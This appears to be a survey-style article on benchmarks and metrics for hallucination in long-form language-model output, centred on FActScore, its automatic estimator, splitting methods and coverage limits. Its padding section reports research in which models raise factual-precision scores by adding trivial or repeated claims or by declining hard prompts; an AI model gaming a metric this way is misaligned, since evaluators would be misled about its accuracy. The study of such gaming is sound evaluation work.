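# Benchmarks for hallucination in long-form text, and why few writing tasks can be scored automatically

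## What a hallucination benchmark for long answers needs

Large language models are programs that generate text. Researchers call statements in that text hallucinations if they are false or have no basis in anything the model received. In a hallucination benchmark, researchers give a model a set of prompts, count the hallucinations in its answers and compute a score they can compare across models. *MAD-Fact* (2025), a paper on evaluating longer answers, notes that most existing hallucination benchmarks ask for very short ones. In practice, people mostly use the models for long-form generation, in which an answer runs to a paragraph or more and contains many separate claims.

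*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) presents SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short-form questions with stored answers. One question is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?", and its stored answer is Michio Sugeno. To grade a new answer, a second language model compares it with the stored one and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. When Wei and colleagues checked 300 graded answers, they disagreed with the grader on two. The question writers had already done the hard part by accepting only questions with one indisputable answer that would not change over time, and by keeping a question only if a second person independently reached the same answer.

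In *HalluLens*, a benchmark from Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) ask models to describe the effects of Cyclone Bejisa on the island of Réunion. A response can't be graded by comparing it with a stored answer, because one good response might focus on crop damage and another on power cuts, with hardly a sentence in common. A response can also be right in its first sentence and wrong in its fourth, so a single verdict on the whole is a poor measure of its accuracy. The grader has to find the claims and check each one against a source. Wei and colleagues say they restricted SimpleQA to short questions to avoid this difficulty, and they leave open whether a model that does well on short questions also writes accurate long answers.

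A model that answers a short factual question correctly may still get the same fact wrong in a long answer. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) tested this in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*. They asked 16 models five factual questions on each of 600 Wikipedia topics, once separately and once as a single longer request. Almost all the models did better when the questions came separately. In the long answers, accuracy fell from 51.3% on the first requested fact to 30.1% on the fifth. The models were small (1 to 12 billion parameters), so the figures may not carry over to the largest systems. But because the facts were the same in both conditions, missing knowledge alone cannot explain the gap.

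### Hallucination and factuality

A hallucination, in the broad sense, is a statement by a model that its input, its training knowledge or an accepted source does not support. Studies differ in which of these they check statements against. Factuality is whether a statement agrees with the world, as represented by a chosen source.

Bang and colleagues use the Olympic Games to illustrate intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations. In the first example, a user supplies a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars and asks where, according to the document, the Games took place. The model answers Paris, which is true but contradicts the document, so the hallucination is intrinsic. In the second example, the user supplies no document and asks about the latest Summer Olympics, and the model replies that they took place in Cape Town, which has never hosted them. This hallucination is extrinsic,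 meaning that the content is inconsistent with the training data and the input neither supports nor refutes it.

Bang and colleagues then add a case that most people would also call a hallucination. A model whose training data end in September 2023 names the Tokyo Games as the latest Summer Olympics. By the end of 2024 that answer is wrong but still consistent with the training data, so they count it as a failure of factuality, not a hallucination. They reclassify TruthfulQA, a widely used set of questions that invite common misconceptions, for the same reason, because a model that repeats a popular falsehood has often learned it from its training data. They want to keep hallucination and factuality separate because the remedies differ. Declining to answer when uncertain reduces a model's hallucinations but adds no knowledge, while access to a search engine can supply newer facts.

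Other researchers don't separate the two. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025) counts as hallucination both the contradiction of verifiable facts and any departure from the user's instructions or input. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a suite of four benchmarks from Google, uses "factuality" for both agreement with a supplied document and agreement with world knowledge.

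Hallucination is easier to separate from factual error in a definition than in a measurement. The support for a claim could be anywhere in a model's training data, so Bang and colleagues check claims against Wikipedia instead, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it. A factuality benchmark could use the same check. Bang and colleagues do exclude web search, because the web contains facts newer than the training data, but on settled topics the score means much the same thing whether it is read as a measure of hallucination or of factuality. The two readings differ for recent events and for true claims that Wikipedia omits.

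### The five parts

A benchmark for long answers needs prompts, a way to split answers into claims, a reference source, a verifier that decides whether the source supports each claim, and a rule that turns the verdicts into a score. LongWiki, the long-answer task in HalluLens, has all five.

Its 250 prompts come from Wikipedia. A language model reads a section of a page and writes a question that needs at least a paragraph in reply. If a trial answer has fewer than four sentences, the question is discarded. Bang and colleagues also leave out the most obscure pages, because models would decline to answer too many questions about them for the test to be informative.

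Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, splits the answers into atomic claims, which are short statements that each carry one piece of information. In the paper's own example, a sentence about the flag of the Japanese Empress yields three claims: the flag has a chrysanthemum design, its background is white, and it is square. The sentence also describes the design as smaller than a similar one, but the list omits this comparison, so the verifier would never receive it.

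The reference source is again Wikipedia. A search step finds pages whose titles match names in the prompt, cuts them into short passages and keeps the five passages closest to the claim. The same Llama model then decides whether those passages support the claim. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) calls the general method "decompose-search-verify" and describes it as the dominant way to evaluate long answers. The best-known early example is FActScore, a 2023 metric for biographies.

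Researchers also have to test how far the verifier agrees with human readers. The judge that Obaid ul Islam and colleagues used had stored answers to compare with, and it agreed with a human annotator on 92.0% of short answers and 94.8% of long ones. In the part of FACTS that covers questions about images, Cheng and colleagues gave their judge the harder job of finding any contradiction in a whole response. Its macro F1 against human annotation (a measure of agreement on which 100 is perfect) was 78.2. The two statistics are not directly comparable, but one would expect agreement to be lower on the harder job.

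### Precision, recall and abstention

Suppose a model answers the cyclone question with 20 atomic claims and the reference source supports 15 of them. Its factual precision, the share of its claims that the source supports, is 15/20, or 75%. If a specialist has listed 25 facts that a full answer should contain, and the answer contains 10 of them, its factual recall is 10/25, or 40%. A more cautious model writes only four claims, all of them supported and all on the list. Its precision is 100% and its recall is 16%. The abstention rate is the share of prompts that a model declines to answer, so a model that declines 10 prompts out of 100 has an abstention rate of 10%.

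Precision alone would put the cautious model first. Most work on long answers nevertheless measures only precision, according to Chen and colleagues. Recall is more trouble, because somebody has to decide beforehand what a complete answer contains. LongWiki uses a cheaper substitute, recall at K, which divides the number of supported claims by a fixed target K, here 32. The first answer then gets 15/32, or 47%, and the cautious one 4/32, or 13%. The final score is the harmonic mean of precision P and this recall R:

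F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

That gives 58% for the first answer and 22% for the second. The choice of rule can also reverse the ranking of real models. In Bang and colleagues' results, Claude 3 Haiku had higher precision than Llama 3.3 70B (65.2% against 52.4%) but a slightly lower F1 (58.5% against 60.0%), because it made fewer supported claims. A weakness of recall at K is that 32 true but trivial statements would get full marks.

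Chen and colleagues do write down what a complete answer contains. Their benchmark, GAMUT, has 1,813 everyday questions about photographs, each with a rubric, a list of criteria for that one question, which human annotators verified. A judge model marks every criterion as met, partly met, missing or contradicted. With M, P, S and C for the four counts, the score within one level of importance is

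s = (M + 0.5P − 2C) / (M + P + S + 2C)

Contradicting a criterion lowers the score far more than omitting it. An answer that meets six of ten criteria scores 0.6 if it omits the other four, but about −0.14 if it contradicts them. The best of the 14 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 58.7% overall.

How a benchmark treats abstention matters as much. In the short-question part of FACTS, OpenAI's o3 answered 57.0% of the questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 55.7% correctly, but GPT-5 declined 13.3% of them and o3 only 1.9%. Of the questions they attempted, GPT-5 got 64.3% right and o3 got 58.2%. Abstention is harder to measure in long answers because a model can leave out one doubtful claim and write the rest, and neither an abstention rate nor precision captures that omission.

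### Measuring models and testing detectors

Researchers call two kinds of test "hallucination benchmarks". One kind estimates how often a given model hallucinates. LongWiki does this, as does *HalluHard* (2026), which covers multi-turn conversations. The other kind tests detectors, which are programs that flag hallucinations. Its makers collect answers, label each one, and check how well a detector's output matches the labels.

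Many recent benchmarks are of this second sort. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 detectors on model answers to questions from 17 datasets, excluding abstentions. Each detector gives every answer a risk score, and the main measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. A detector that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Li and colleagues label whole answers because they found smaller units hard to define consistently across tasks as different as summaries and computer code. Whole-answer labels lose little information when answers are short, but a page with one false claim among forty also gets only a single label.

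*LongNovel* (2026) tests how well eleven language models detect hallucinations in summaries of novels. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) tests detectors on long answers to factual prompts. Its best detector, a classifier trained on the internal signals of Llama 3.3 70B, scored 0.93. Semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning, scored 0.68.

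Such a figure doesn't show how often Llama 3.3 70B hallucinates, because a detector could reach 0.93 on a model that errs in 5% of its answers or in half of them. Detector tests are still relevant to measuring models, because a verifier is itself a detector and its mistakes affect the model's score. Researchers can study these mistakes with FastFact-Bench, one of the datasets in *ElementCheck* (2026), which contains 400 stored answers averaging 465 words. Human annotators corrected the claims extracted from these answers and judged whether each claim is true, so researchers can see whether an automatic checker fails at splitting the text into claims or at verifying them.

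### What the existing benchmarks cover

Existing benchmarks for long answers appear to cover few kinds of writing. As a first check, the table below counts the 28 representative benchmarks for long-form generation listed in *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). The survey gives each benchmark's task, the aspect it targets and its grading method. Many benchmarks use more than one method. "Conventional metric" means a score that needs neither a human reader nor a large language model as judge.

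| Task type | Benchmarks | Conventional metric | Language model as judge | Human graders | Factuality as the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 14 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Summarisation | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Instruction following | 9 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Mixed | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Half of the benchmarks pose questions. Two of those concern medicine and one concerns scientific papers; none of the benchmarks targets law. The instruction-following group comes closest to what people ordinarily mean by writing. It includes stories, emails, reviews and structured documents from 25 professional fields, but Liu and colleagues do not list factuality as the target of any benchmark in the group. The three benchmarks that target factuality are FActScore, LongFact (a set of machine-written prompts on many topics) and FACTS Grounding, the long-answer part of Google's suite.

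Thirteen of the 28 use ROUGE or BLEU, two older metrics that count the words and phrases an answer shares with a reference text. *GEIS* (2026), a paper on generating long articles, notes that these metrics fall short partly because an article often has no single reference answer and could follow any of several outlines. They also barely detect factual errors, since changing one date in a page of text hardly affects its overlap with the reference.

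The list is only a selection. It predates GAMUT and the other benchmarks of 2026, and a benchmark with a "general" target can still include a check of facts, as ExpertQA does. But Bhardwaj, Kempe and Rudner (2025) describe the same shortage in *Embedding Trust*. They say the options for open-ended long answers are much more limited than those for multiple-choice tasks, because it is difficult to find a metric that is both meaningful and practical to compute. Their own experiments used biographies, trivia topics and books, with reference text from Wikipedia for all three.

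Studies that use human graders cover a different mix of tasks. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) examined 284 papers that study long-form generation and include human evaluation. Dialogue was the most frequent task, with 40 papers, followed by summarisation and safety with 26 each, question answering with 18 and story generation with 13. Question answering therefore makes up about 6% of these papers, compared with half of the benchmarks, though a count of papers is only roughly comparable with a count of benchmarks.

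When each prompt comes with a document, nobody has to search for a source to check the answer against. FACTS Grounding does this with documents from finance, technology, retail, medicine and law. However, its makers told prompt writers to avoid requests that required creativity, expert knowledge, mathematical or logical reasoning, or interpretation of the author's intent. The benchmark can therefore include a legal document, but only with requests whose answers a careful reader without legal training could check against the text.

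## The biography task and its automatic metric

FActScore is the share of claims in a machine-written biography that Wikipedia supports. In *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) first paid people to check the claims, then built a program to estimate the score those people would have given. Papers call both the human score and the estimate FActScore, although the two can differ by several points.

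### From a prompt to a score

The prompt is "Tell me a bio of", followed by a name. Some models reply that they know nothing about the person, and simple rules remove those replies before scoring. Min and colleagues split each remaining answer into sentences and use InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, to break each sentence into atomic claims, giving it examples to follow. A person or a program then checks each claim against English Wikipedia.

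One sentence in their data says that Ylona Garcia has appeared in various television shows and names three. It contains eight claims. Wikipedia supports four of them: she has appeared in various shows, she has appeared in *ASAP*, *ASAP* is a television show, and its initials stand for All-Star Sunday Afternoon Party. Wikipedia does not support the two claims that she appeared in the other shows. The annotators marked the last two claims, that those are television shows, as irrelevant because they belong in her biography only if she appeared in them. Irrelevant claims count against the model, so the sentence scores 4/8, or 50%.

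In symbols, let A be the list of atomic claims in an answer y, let |A| be the number of claims in it, and let C be the reference source. The score of the answer is

f(y) = (number of claims in A that C supports) / |A|

and the score of a model M is

FActScore(M) = average of f(M(x)) over the prompts x that M answers

The metric averages scores across answers, so a biography with ten claims counts as much as one with sixty. It excludes prompts that the model declines to answer.

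The formula rests on three assumptions: nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, every claim matters equally, and the statements in the source do not conflict or overlap. Min and colleagues chose biographies because they contain specific, objective statements, which are easier to check against a source than opinions or vague generalisations. They chose Wikipedia as the source because it covers people reasonably well and is reasonably consistent. Biographies also let them vary the subjects' nationality, profession and fame without changing the prompt.

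Two annotators independently labelled a tenth of the data and agreed on 88% to 96% of the claims, depending on the model. Min and colleagues attribute about 70% of the disagreements to claims that are debatable. For instance, the Wikipedia page on Gerhard Fischer has "inventor" in its title, but according to its text, Alexander Graham Bell had invented a metal detector some forty years before Fischer's patent. Wikipedia also contradicts itself occasionally, for example by giving both 2008 and 2009 as the year Tim Fischer became Australia's ambassador to the Holy See. Such cases were rare enough that the first and third assumptions look safe for biographies.

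Min and colleagues follow earlier practice in weighting all claims equally and offer no argument specific to biographies. This looks like the weakest of the assumptions. A wrong birth year lowers the score as much as a wrong profession, and the splitting step can count the same information several times. One of the examples that InstructGPT receives splits a clause about Michael Collins into five claims, from "Collins became an astronaut" to a full version with the group, NASA and the year 1963, so a model that gets the clause right receives credit five times.

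### The human study

Min and colleagues drew 183 people with Wikipedia pages from Wikidata, a structured database linked to Wikipedia, and divided them into 20 groups by five levels of fame and four world regions. InstructGPT, an early version of ChatGPT, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, wrote the biographies. Freelancers corrected the division of each biography into claims and labelled the claims, at a cost of about $4 per biography.

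| System | Prompts declined | Claims per answer | Human FActScore | Score if a declined prompt counts as zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 0.5% | 26.3 | 42.5% | 42.3% |
| ChatGPT | 14.2% | 34.7 | 58.3% | 50.0% |
| PerplexityAI | 9.3% | 40.8 | 71.5% | 64.9% |

These scores are old, and current models do much better. PerplexityAI's score surprised Min and colleagues because the system could have scored 100% by copying the right Wikipedia page. It lost more points to irrelevant claims than to unsupported ones, often because it copied search results that had little to do with the person.

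All three systems did worse on less famous people. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known group to 16% for the most obscure. Even PerplexityAI, which had access to search, lost half of its score over the same range.

Precision also fell towards the end of each biography. Min and colleagues suggested that early facts such as nationality and profession are more common in training text, and that one error may lead to more. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, tested the second idea on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They put errors into the first sentence of each biography, such as a wrong birth date for Harrison Ford, and let the model continue. Precision in the first sentence dropped from 97.1% to 83.0%, but precision in the rest of the biography was about 91% with or without the added errors. Adjacent claims had a weak tendency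 to be wrong together, but claims further apart did not.

Zhao and colleagues found that accuracy fell more when the model kept writing about a single topic than when it moved between topics. They conclude that the model states what it knows best first and then runs short of reliable facts. A shortage of facts cannot fully explain the errors Obaid ul Islam and colleagues saw in smaller models, which got some facts wrong in a long answer but right when asked about them separately.

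### The automatic estimator

The program follows the same steps as the human annotators. InstructGPT splits the answer into claims, a search step picks five passages from the biography subject's Wikipedia page, and a language model uses them to label each claim "True" or "False". Min and colleagues tried both ChatGPT and Inst-LLaMA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, as the verifier.

They also varied how claims are verified. In the simplest variant, the verifier judges the claim from memory, without any passages. Another method hides each word of the claim in turn, uses reference text to estimate that word's probability, and accepts the claim if the average probability passes a threshold. A combined variant accepts a claim only if it passes both the passage check and the word-probability check.

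The table gives the estimated score minus the human score, in percentage points. A plus sign means the estimate was too high. The last row shows the differences that would result if the verifier's verdicts were random, giving every system a score of 50%.

| Verifier | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI | Largest error | Correct ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inst-LLaMA, memory only | +7.1 | −7.8 | −34.7 | 34.7 | no |
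| Word probability only | +14.8 | +13.7 | +1.4 | 14.8 | yes |
| Inst-LLaMA, passages | +14.1 | +17.1 | +0.1 | 17.1 | no |
| Inst-LLaMA, passages and word probability | −1.4 | +0.4 | −9.9 | 9.9 | yes |
| ChatGPT, memory only | +39.6 | +31.7 | +3.3 | 39.6 | no |
| ChatGPT, passages | +5.1 | +6.8 | +0.8 | 6.8 | yes |
| ChatGPT, passages and word probability | −5.2 | −4.7 | −8.7 | 8.7 | yes |
| Random verdicts | +7.5 | −8.3 | −21.5 | 21.5 | no |

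Min and colleagues report an error rate below 2%, which is correct if the best variant is picked separately for each system, giving errors of 1.4, 0.4 and 0.1 points. No single variant stays below 2 points on all three systems. The safest choice, ChatGPT with passages, is off by up to 6.8 points. A researcher could find the best variant for a new system only by having people grade that system's answers, which the estimator was meant to avoid.

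Min and colleagues recommend running both of the best variants, Inst-LLaMA with the combined check and ChatGPT with passages, and reporting how well they agree. They did this for 500 more names, with biographies by twelve models and by human writers, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.99. This is good evidence of the order of the models but little evidence of the level of their scores, since two sets can correlate perfectly even if every score in one is ten points higher than in the other.

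The random row shows that an estimated score can be close to the human score even when the individual verdicts are unreliable. Random verdicts come within 7.5 points of InstructGPT's human score, closer than Inst-LLaMA with passages, because the human score is near 50%. Mistakes in opposite directions also cancel out. If a biography has 70 true claims and 30 false ones, and the verifier wrongly rejects ten of the true claims and wrongly accepts ten of the false ones, the estimated score is still 70%.

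Min and colleagues therefore also measured how well the verifiers found individual unsupported claims, using F1 on a scale of 0 to 100. ChatGPT with passages scored 87.5 on InstructGPT's answers but only 65.8 on PerplexityAI's, where its overall estimate was almost exact. On InstructGPT's answers it scored higher than the combined Inst-LLaMA check (83.2), but its overall estimate was worse. It mostly erred by accepting claims that Wikipedia does not support. The estimator is therefore better suited to averages over many biographies than to identifying which sentences are unsupported.

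Min and colleagues also tested the method outside biographies. They asked ChatGPT to summarise ten papers on language processing and checked the claims against an archive of such papers. The human score was 66.2% and the estimate was 73.6%, an error comparable to those in the table. Ten prompts are too few to support firm conclusions, and Min and colleagues say the method does not suit nuanced or debatable material, or sources that often conflict.

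### How the score moves

Suppose a model writes 30 claims about a physicist and Wikipedia supports 24 of them, for a score of 80%. The model then adds ten true but trivial claims, such as that she was a person, had a career, and was known for her work. Wikipedia now supports 34 of the 40 claims, so the score rises to 85% even though all six errors are still in the text.

Suppose the model usually scores 85% on well-known people and 35% on obscure ones. On ten prompts, six about well-known people and four about obscure ones, its FActScore is (6 × 85 + 4 × 35)/10 = 65%. If it declines the four prompts about obscure people, they drop out of the average and the score rises to 85%, although the other six biographies are no more accurate than before.

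Part of that rise is deserved, since declining to write a biography is arguably better than writing one that is two-thirds invented. But readers can't tell from the score alone whether a model is accurate or merely selective about which prompts it answers. In the human study, ChatGPT leads InstructGPT by 15.8 points on the official score, but by 7.7 if declined prompts count as zero. Min and colleagues recommend publishing the abstention rate and the average number of claims next to the score. These figures show differences that precision doesn't measure. In the larger run, GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar precision, but GPT-4 wrote an average of 61 claims per biography to ChatGPT's 37 and declined slightly fewer prompts.

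### Padding

Padding also raises the scores of real models. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, trained models to write biographies that were full of trivial statements or that repeated the same easy facts in different words. Mistral 7B, a small open model, scored 54.0% on FActScore when it answered normally, 83.0% with trivial claims and 78.0% with repeated ones. GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019, reached 82.2% with trivial claims. FActScore includes a length penalty, as *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) notes, but the penalty applies only to short answers, so it cannot stop a model from raising its score by writing more.

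Jiang and colleagues' remedy is Core, a filter that sits between the splitting step and the verifier. It uses entailment: one statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "Collins was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11" entails "Collins was a pilot", so the filter never keeps both. To decide which claims to keep, it gives each one a weight for how informative it is:

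w(c) = −log P(c | H)

Here H is a set of platitudes that are true of nearly anyone in the domain, such as "this person exists", and P is a model's estimate of how probable the claim c is given those platitudes. With natural logarithms, a claim with a probability of 0.99 has a weight of 0.01, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a weight of 4.6. The program picks claims so that none entails another and their total weight is as large as possible. It also leaves out claims that follow from the platitudes. FActScore then checks the remaining claims.

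With the filter, Mistral's normal biographies scored 49.6%, its trivial ones 36.2% and its repetitive ones 21.9%. GPT-2's trivial biographies fell to 0.68%. Jiang and colleagues also inserted errors into ordinary biographies and then padded the text. Enough padding raised the damaged biographies' scores above those of the undamaged ones when the filter was off, but never when it was on.

The filter convincingly counters the two tricks it targets. However, Jiang and colleagues had no human judgments of what score a padded biography should get, and they caution that other tricks may get through and that the filter is only as good as the models that judge entailment and probability. Padding matters most if developers train a model to raise its FActScore, as some have done, because training could reward padding that nobody intended.

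### True claims about the wrong person

A biography can be false even if every claim in it is true of somebody. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) asked a Llama model for a biography of Dick Hanley. The answer gives the birth date of a swimmer, born in 1936, and the death date of an American football figure with the same name, who died in 1970. A reader would assume both dates belong to one man. Wikipedia supports each claim on one man's page or the other's, so the biography's FActScore is 100%.

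To see how common this is, Chiang and Lee collected 500 names, each shared by an average of 4.6 people on Wikipedia. They gave each model five retrieved passages, which could be about different people, and asked for a biography. Their revised metric, D-FActScore, groups the claims that a reader would attribute to the same person. It then finds the Wikipedia page that best fits each group and checks every claim in the group against that page alone.

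Human annotators scored 100 biographies per model under both definitions:

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Llama 13B chat | 94.8% | 78.4% |
| Tulu 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% |

The revision reverses the ranking of the two open models. Llama tended to copy sentences from the passages, which earns a high FActScore, while Tulu was better at distinguishing people who share a name. ChatGPT often wrote separate biographies for them.

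Chiang and Lee chose these names to provoke the error, so the 16-point gap does not show how large the error is for ordinary names. For the original task, Jiang and colleagues report that Min and colleagues kept only people with a single matching Wikipedia page, and the automatic estimator takes its passages from that page alone, so it should reject most facts about a namesake. The risk is greater for people who apply the metric to new names or check claims against all of Wikipedia.

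An automatic version of D-FActScore ranked the three models correctly but is too lenient. It gave Llama 86.4%, 8 points above the human figure. Chiang and Lee also point out that neither metric covers nonsensical links between true claims, as in "Because Mount Fuji is the highest mountain in Japan, the population of Tokyo is about 14 million." Few sentences in a biography depend on links between claims, but an argument or a legal analysis consists largely of them.

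### How the text is split

Wanner and colleagues scored the biographies that Min and colleagues had released, 500 from each of 12 models, and varied only the method of splitting the text into claims. Across methods, the average FActScore ranged from 24.1% to 35.3%, and the average number of claims per biography ranged from about 20 to 44.

The range of scores somewhat overstates the problem. The 24.1% comes from a method that splits sentences by grammatical analysis, and 14% of the claims it produces do not follow from the original sentence. One of its claims was "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". The methods that prompt a language model, with or without a grammatical parse, all score between 33.0% and 35.3%. For GPT-4's biographies alone, their scores still range from 51.1% to 56.1%, which is enough to reverse a close comparison between two papers that split text differently.

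Wanner and colleagues offer two remedies. The first is DecompScore, the average number of claims per biography that the original sentences support. Methods score well if they split finely without inventing anything. Their splitting prompt, with examples based on Bertrand Russell's idea of atomic facts, scores 42.3, against 31.7 for FActScore's prompt. The second remedy is to discard any claim that is not supported by the sentence it came from, so that the model under test isn't penalized for mistakes in the splitting step.

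Discarding such claims raised GPT-4's score from 55.9% to 62.0% and ChatGPT's from 52.2% to 59.9%. Bad splitting probably explains only part of the change, and much of it may come from removing refusals. The released data include replies in which a model says it has no information about the person, and Wanner and colleagues split those into claims too. Models that frequently declined to answer gained the most, while scores for InstructGPT and the Alpaca models, which almost never declined, hardly changed.

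None of this establishes the correct way to split a text. DecompScore favours more claims, but more is not obviously better if the claims repeat each other, which Core is designed to prevent. *DecMetrics* (2025) adds other tests of splitting, including one that estimates how completely the claims together cover the original text. For comparing models, using the same splitter as everyone else is probably more important than using the best one.

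### Biographies by newer models

Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of the original 183 people at different lengths. Factual precision was 94.5% at about 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. Their own checker searches the web if the Wikipedia page does not support a claim, so these figures aren't directly comparable with ChatGPT's 58.3%. Even so, such a large difference must mostly reflect better models.

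They built that checker because the original estimator had begun to reject too many true claims. Three annotators who could use the internet freely judged 786 claims from the biography task. FActScore matched their majority verdict on 70.0% of the claims, and the new checker matched it on 89.3%. In one case, FActScore rejected the claim that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate* because it had checked the claim only against the page on Lanny Flaherty, the subject of the biography.

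In 2023, Min and colleagues checked for missing coverage by searching the whole web for evidence of 30 of ChatGPT's unsupported claims about obscure people. They found support for only three. Most rejected claims were false at that time, but as models improve, a larger share of rejected claims are true. If nine in ten of Zhao and colleagues' 786 claims were true, roughly the rate in GPT-4o's biographies, then false claims that FActScore accepted could explain at most a third of the disagreements. The rest, at least 20 per 100 claims, would be true claims that it rejected.

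OpenAI has reported error rates on the FActScore prompts for its 2025 models. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* gives rates without web access of 3.7% for gpt-5-thinking, which is the deeper reasoning model in OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card, 5.6% for GPT-4o, and 24.2% for o3. Newer models have not always been more accurate, since o3 is a reasoning model released after GPT-4o and before GPT-5. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* gives rates with web access of 1.0% for gpt-5-thinking and 5.7% for o3. Without web access, all three models had higher error rates on biographies than on the LongFact prompts in the same chart, which cover many other topics.

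Differences this small are hard to measure reliably. The three 2023 systems were 13 to 16 points apart, so an estimator that was off by five points could still rank them. GPT-4o and gpt-5-thinking are only 1.9 points apart offline, which is less than the largest error of any variant that Min and colleagues tested and the rate at which their human annotators disagreed. OpenAI's charts also omit abstention rates and claim counts, so readers can't tell whether the lower error rate came with fewer claims.

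The task has also begun to vary. The biography prompt in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) tells the model to leave out anything uncertain and not to "pad with guesses", which should raise precision without any change in the model. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) uses biographies of 524 computer scientists written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It starts from a list of known facts about each person, rather than from the claims in the biography, and checks how many of those facts are consistent with the biography.

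In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) avoided the problem of an incomplete reference source by checking biographies of himself. He is a software researcher with no known namesakes. He asked models for a "biography of Martin Monperrus" and used his own knowledge to mark every false statement. Of the 33 models in his full results, 13 made no errors, among them GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini 3 Pro made four errors and Grok 4 made nine, including awards he never won. Models also invented research groups and postdoctoral posts, and gave his birth year as 1978 instead of 1981.

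His grading is probably more reliable than a check against Wikipedia, and it works for a person with little public information about them. But he counts errors without dividing by the number of claims, which favors short answers. The shortest answer, by GPT-5 nano, had no errors, while the longest, by gpt-oss-20b, was eight times as long and had at least ten. Gemma 3 1B, a tiny model, tied with GPT-5.1 at two errors, but this is weak evidence that they are equally accurate, since the test used one person and one answer per model.

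Monperrus also tested whether a language model could do the grading. He gave each judge model a biography and a list of all the errors he had found in any model's answer, and asked which of those errors the biography contained. Gemini 3 Pro reached an F1 of 0.93 and GPT-4o mini only 0.29. Even Gemini 3 Pro would miss any error that was not on his list.

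## Why most kinds of writing lack an automatic check

A program can score thousands of biographies because biographies come close to meeting four conditions. A checker can judge each claim separately, informed readers mostly agree on the verdicts, Wikipedia covers the subject, and researchers have paid for enough human labels to test the program. Most other kinds of writing fail at least one of these conditions.

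A claim can be judged on its own only if it keeps its meaning outside the text. In their instructions to annotators, Min and colleagues discuss a sentence saying that Marie Curie won her chemistry Nobel while she was at the Sorbonne. One claim in it is that she was at the Sorbonne. Annotators had to reject that claim if she was there only at some other time, because the sentence is about when she won. A program given only the short claim would accept it. The problem is worse for computer code. An answer may define a function in its first lines and call it later, and a web search for that function alone finds nothing. The judge in *HalluHard*, which covers coding, law, medicine and research, therefore reads each coding answer as a whole.

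If two qualified readers reach opposite verdicts on a claim, no program can match both. For *HalluHard*, two postgraduate students judged whether cited works supported the claims in answers to research questions, and they agreed on 92.5% of the claims. That is within the range that Min and colleagues found for biographies. But agreement rates depend on how often annotators use each label. Two annotators who each rejected 80% of claims at random would still agree on 68% of them (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

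Checking a claim automatically requires a source that covers the subject and a search that finds the right part of it. Min and colleagues examined 30 claims about people that ChatGPT had misjudged even though it was given passages from the person's Wikipedia page. In 70% of cases, the passages contained no direct evidence either way. In only 3%, ChatGPT had the right passage but misread it. Most of the errors therefore came from the search, even though the source was a single Wikipedia page.

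Finally, researchers need human verdicts to compare with the program's. The same program will return a score for a legal memorandum or a biography, but the score alone doesn't show whether the program's verdicts are accurate.

### Six kinds of writing

The table shows how well six kinds of writing meet the four conditions. The ratings are rough judgements, and a particular document could rate higher or lower than its kind.

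| Kind of writing | Claims can be judged singly | Informed readers agree | A source covers the subject and search can find it | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biography | Mostly | Mostly | Yes, for well-known people | About 500 answers |
| Report on recent news | Mostly | On events, less on causes | Partly, since facts change | Some, from journalists and fact-checkers |
| Literature review | Partly | On single papers, less on a whole field | Partly, since full texts can be hard to open | Few |
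| Legal memorandum | Seldom | On what a statute says, less on how it applies | Partly, since the client's facts are private | Few |
| Advice to a patient | Seldom | Often not | No, since much of the evidence is in the patient's record | Mostly for general questions |
| Data analysis | Partly | On arithmetic, less on causes | Only the data set itself | Very few |

The sample sentences below are invented. A biography might say, "Ada Lovelace died in London in 1852." That sentence makes sense alone, nobody disputes it, and an encyclopedia entry on her would give the place and year. A biography can also contain sentences that fail these tests, such as one praising the subject's warm personality. Min and colleagues told annotators to reject such remarks unless Wikipedia had something similar.

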